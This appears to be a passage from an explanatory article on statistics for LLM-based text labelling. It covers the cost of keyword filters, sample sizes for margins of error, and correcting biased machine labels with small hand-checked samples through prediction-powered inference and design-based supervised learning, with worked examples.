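With Luna, the narrow list saves $170 compared with no filter, or less than a cent for each complaint it loses. The wide list costs $12.25 more than the narrow one and recovers 15,000 of those complaints, so it is almost certainly worth using. With Astra, the narrow list saves 68 cents per lost complaint compared with no filter, and a company that only needs examples might accept the loss. As language models get cheaper, it makes more sense to widen the filter or remove it.

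The posts that the narrow list misses also differ from the ones it catches. A customer who writes "dead by lunchtime" may be younger or angrier than one who writes "poor battery performance". No later step can recover the missed posts. If customers adopt new slang and the list goes from catching 80% of complaints to catching 60%, the count drops by a quarter even though the batteries are no better.

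Measuring the loss requires checking the discarded posts. Only about one in 500 posts the narrow list rejects is a complaint, so hand-checking 1,000 of them would find about two. It is better to run Luna on 100,000 randomly chosen rejects, which costs $1.75, and have a person check the posts it flags. The sample would contain about 200 complaints. If Luna flagged those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the person would have about 1,200 posts to check, which would cost $200.

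### Labelling only a sample

Many questions are about a share, such as the percentage of reviews that are favourable, and a random sample can answer them. The 95% margin for a share p in a sample of n texts is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is one half. To keep it within one percentage point, n has to be 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 9,600. The size of the collection isn't in the formula, so 9,600 texts are enough for a million reviews or for ten billion. (A small collection needs somewhat fewer.)

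| Margin | Texts needed | Labelled by hand | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | $64 | under 1 cent | $0.54 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | $178 | 2 cents | $1.50 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | $1,601 | 17 cents | $13 |
| ±0.1 point | 960,400 | $160,000 | $17 | $1,345 |

Sampling removes much of the reason to use a lexicon or an encoder at high volume. The firm with 100 million posts a day would spend $639,000 a year to run Luna on all of them, or $36,500 to run an encoder. If its clients want only the daily share of favourable posts, Luna can estimate it from a sample for about $61 a year. A lexicon applied to every post avoids sampling error but still makes systematic errors.

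Rare categories need larger samples. If 0.4% of posts report a safety problem, a sample of 9,600 will contain about 38 such posts, and the margin of error will be 0.13 points, a third of the share itself. Comparisons are also less precise than single estimates. If two months are each measured to within one point, the difference between them has a margin of about 1.4 points.

### Correcting biased machine labels

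These margins account for sampling error but not for wrong labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. Labels from the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. These models are now out of date, but more accurate labels don't remove the problem. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami, Hinck and colleagues ran a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, yet a 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time.

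A small hand-checked sample can correct the bias in machine results. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure the average machine error in the sample and subtract it from the machine's result for the whole collection.

Suppose Luna labels a million reviews and finds that 70% are positive. A person then labels 1,000 of them, chosen at random:

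| | Person: positive | Person: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Luna: positive | 620 | 80 |
| Luna: negative | 20 | 280 |

Luna labelled 700 of the 1,000 as positive and the person labelled 640, so Luna's share is 6 points too high. The corrected share for the million reviews is 70% − 6% = 64%. The margin depends mostly on how much the errors vary:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 1,000 + variance of Luna's labels / 1,000,000)

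The error is +1 for 80 reviews, −1 for 20 and 0 for the other 900. Its variance is 0.1 − 0.06² = 0.096, and the variance of Luna's labels is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's labels, uncorrected | 70% | ±0.1 points |
| The 1,000 hand labels alone | 64% | ±3.0 points |
| Luna's labels, corrected | 64% | ±1.9 points |

The uncorrected estimate looks the most precise but is wrong by 6 points. Reaching a margin of ±1.9 points with hand labels alone would take about 2,400 labels, so Luna's labels save about $230 of hand labelling. Luna doesn't have to process the whole collection. Running it on 100,000 reviews costs $1.75 and still gives a margin of ±1.9 points.

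In its basic form, the correction makes the estimate less precise if the machine's errors vary more than the true labels do, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. This can easily happen with rare categories. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 54 of Yugabyte's 533 support tickets and missed nine of the 26 unhappy customers. Those errors have about 2.4 times the variance of the true labels, so using Gemini's flags to estimate the share of unhappy customers would make the margin of error about 55% wider than using hand labels alone. Newer versions avoid this by giving poor predictions less weight.

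Song and colleagues also warn against correcting a classifier with the same texts that trained it. The classifier makes fewer errors on those texts than on new ones, so the margin of error is too narrow. Rewriting a prompt until it fits the hand-checked texts probably causes a milder version of the same problem.

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, extends the idea to regressions, for example to test whether men's posts are more hostile than women's. It gives each text an adjusted label:

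adjusted label = predicted label + (hand label − predicted label) / chance of being checked

Unchecked texts keep their predicted labels. Suppose a model gives 100 harmless posts a hostility score of 0.9 each, and a person checks one of them at random and labels it 0. The 99 unchecked posts keep 0.9, and the checked one becomes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) / 0.01 = −89.1. That number is meaningless as a score for one post, but the 100 adjusted labels add up to zero, the correct total.

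The researcher can check some kinds of text more often than others, but has to know each text's chance of being checked and keep it above zero. Texts discarded by a keyword filter have no chance of being checked, so the correction can't account for them.

Hand labels can be wrong too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a method in which two people label the sample, and an expert reviews part of it to correct for their mistakes. In the paper's tests, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The expert has to review some texts on which the two people agree, because both may be wrong. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using the language model's probabilities instead of its single best label can also make a correction more efficient.

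A correction makes the margin of error accurate, often by widening it. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real effects that a study missed. Using 100 hand labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false positives may therefore do well with a few hundred hand labels and no language model.

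### Subgroups and single texts

A sample that is large enough for a whole collection can be too small for its parts. If a shop divides 9,600 reviews equally among 50 products, each product gets 192, and the margin of error for each is about 7 points. Measuring every product to within one point takes about 480,000 reviews. Luna would label those for $8.40, so the shop may as well pay $17.50 to label all one million.

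The hand-checked sample is the expensive part. Checking 1,000 reviews for each of 50 products costs $8,333. Using one correction for all the products would be cheaper, but it can be misleading. Suppose Luna's share is 2 points too high for kettles and 10 points too high for toasters. Subtracting the average error of 6 from both leaves kettles 4 points too low and toasters 4 points too high, so the difference between them is still off by 8 points. Comparing men and women carries the same risk, because classifiers make more errors on men's posts.

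Collecting human labels mainly where the language model is least reliable can reduce the cost. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies this approach to questions on which groups of readers disagree. Its method predicts the model's error for each demographic group and collects more human labels from the groups with the largest predicted errors.

A company that has to act on individual texts can't rely on sampling. A phone maker can estimate from a sample that 0.4% of posts report a safety problem, but it has to run some method on every post to find the customer whose battery caught fire.
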